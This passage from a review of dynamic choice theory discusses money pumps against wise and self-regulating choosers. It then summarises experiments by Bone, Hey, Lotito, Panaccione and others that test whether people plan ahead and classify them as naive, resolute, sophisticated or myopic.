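A wise chooser's behavior in the Upfront pump depends on how long its resolve lasts. The results below are for a chooser that uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule to choose among the remaining plans.

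| How long its resolve lasts | Results it can plan for | Results the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| It has none | A−, B | A− |
| Through the second offer | A−, B, C | A−, B, C |
| Through the third offer | A, A−, B, C | A, B, C |

An agent without resolve pays, just as it would if it reasoned backward, while an agent with enough resolve never pays. An agent with an intermediate amount of resolve can resist B at the second offer but not C at the third, so it can't plan to keep A. Without A among the available options, nothing covers A−, so the rule allows the agent to pay but doesn't require it to.

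Under wise choice, separability is partly a question of fact. An agent should take into account any influence its resolutions have on what it does later. If they have none, it should reason as a sophisticated chooser would. Rabinowicz notes that a wise chooser needs only to predict its later choices correctly, and need not expect them to be rational.

### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed's self-regulating agent does not stick to a plan. It declines A− in the Upfront pump because it would not choose A− from the full list of results. It then takes either B at the second offer or C at the third. It doesn't keep A, because at the third offer only A and C remain and it prefers C to A.

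Gustafsson's proof that declining is irrational applies to this agent too. Ahmed replied that the agent should choose an option that, given what it will do later, leads to a result it would accept from the full list. B passes this test and A− fails it. Gustafsson considers this circular, because the test is practically the same as self-regulation. They disagree about whether A should count against A− when the agent knows it will not end up with A. Separability does not settle this, because the agent can still reach A at the first offer.

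Gustafsson's pump against self-regulation avoids the dispute by making both available results unacceptable. The agent pays for G−, a worse version of its gamble G, because it foresees later swaps that would leave it with the same chances of even worse prizes. A resolute agent could avoid both results by planning to keep G and refuse every swap.

The pump also assumes that the agent compares gambles by their overall chances. An agent that instead compares them case by case prefers the swapped prize in every case, so it would decline G− and accept the swap. Gustafsson notes that these two ways of comparing gambles contradict each other for anyone with such a cycle. An agent can therefore avoid this pump by always comparing case by case, but it must then prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of strictly worse prizes.

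### Do people plan ahead?

Experimenters have tried to learn which of these approaches people follow. In *Do People Plan?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006) began with a simpler question, whether people look ahead at all. Each participant chose up or down, a chance event followed, the participant chose again, and a second chance event determined the prize. At each chance event, up and down were equally likely. In one of their decision trees, the two halves compare as follows.

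| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight prizes | £11.88 | £9.25 |
| Prizes left after a sensible second choice | £20, £16, £8, £6 | £20, £17, £15, £8 |
| Average of those four | £12.50 | £15.00 |

Anyone who looks ahead and prefers more money to less should go down, although up looks better to someone who ignores the second choice. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents would all go down. Every tree in the experiment had this feature.

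Among 55 people who each tried four such trees, only 34% of first choices were correct. The figure was 33% for another 45 people, who had to commit to their second choices when making the first, and 31% for 26 pairs in which one person made the first choice, the other made the second, and both received the same prize. In every group, more than 90% of second choices were correct. Bone and colleagues conclude that most participants did not plan ahead. The only assumption they need about stable preferences is that people expect to keep preferring better chances of money to worse ones.

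### Classifying the planners

Naive, resolute and sophisticated people behave differently only if their preferences violate expected utility theory, so experimenters need people with such preferences to tell the three types apart. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used decision trees like this one. A person can accept a gamble that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise, or go on. Someone who goes on has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50, and a 75% chance of getting nothing.

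Suppose the person prefers the sure £30 to the 80% chance of £50. At the start, however, they rank the plan to gamble first, the £31 prospect second, and the plan to take the £30 third. A naive person turns down the £31 prospect, intending to gamble, but then takes the £30. A resolute person turns it down and gambles as planned. A sophisticated person foresees that they would take the £30, so they accept the £31 prospect. Only the naive person ends up with a prospect that, however chance turns out, is worse than an available alternative.

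Fifty students each made choices in twelve decision trees and bid for the right to play them. Hey and Lotito then estimated which type best fitted each student.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a different task, with 71 participants in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between two possible events, one of which was then drawn at random. They then divided the money they had placed on that event between two further events, and one of those was drawn. Their winnings for the round were whatever they had placed on the second event drawn. Everyone played 27 rounds with different probabilities and was paid for one round chosen at random.

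For one possible set of preferences, the four types would act as follows when the first event has a 60% probability and the more likely of the two events after it has a 70% probability.

| Type | Placed on the first event | Then placed on the likelier event |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 |
| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 |
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 |

The naive and resolute types begin alike, but only the resolute type makes the second division that it originally wanted.

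The shares differed greatly between the two studies. The last column includes only the people in Rome for whom one type fitted significantly better than the others.

| Type | 50 students in York | 71 people in Rome | 36 clearest cases in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Not tested | 10% | 17% |
| Naive | 50% | 13% | 6% |
| Resolute | 40% | 55% | 61% |
| Sophisticated | 10% | 23% | 17% |

Sophisticated choosers, the type economists usually assume, were a minority in both studies. The York result is weaker than it looks because some of the students may have been expected-utility maximizers. Among the 28 who clearly were not, 15 best fitted the naive type, 12 the resolute type and one the sophisticated type. When Hey and Panaccione tested the Rome study's method on simulated data, it misidentified myopic people 30% of the time but nearly always recognised the other types.

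These classifications depend much more on stable preferences than the planning experiment does. Both studies assume that each person has one utility function and one way of weighting probabilities throughout the session. Hey and Panaccione describe people who violate expected utility theory as having preferences that change over time, but in their model only the remaining prospects change. If someone really became bolder after surviving the first chance event, the method would have to treat this as evidence of their type or as random error. The choices alone also cannot show why a person is resolute, because someone who resists a temptation, someone who no longer feels it and someone who values keeping plans could all divide their money in the same way.

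Later experiments replace the known probabilities with ambiguous ones. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* classifies people whose choices do not fit expected utility theory as resolute, naive or sophisticated, and finds that more than half of all participants do not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. People may therefore depart from their plans because of how they handle new information, even if their tastes stay fixed. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, adapted the two-stage division of money and found that a significant share of people were resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility maximizers. Myopic choice was slightly more common when the money was hypothetical.
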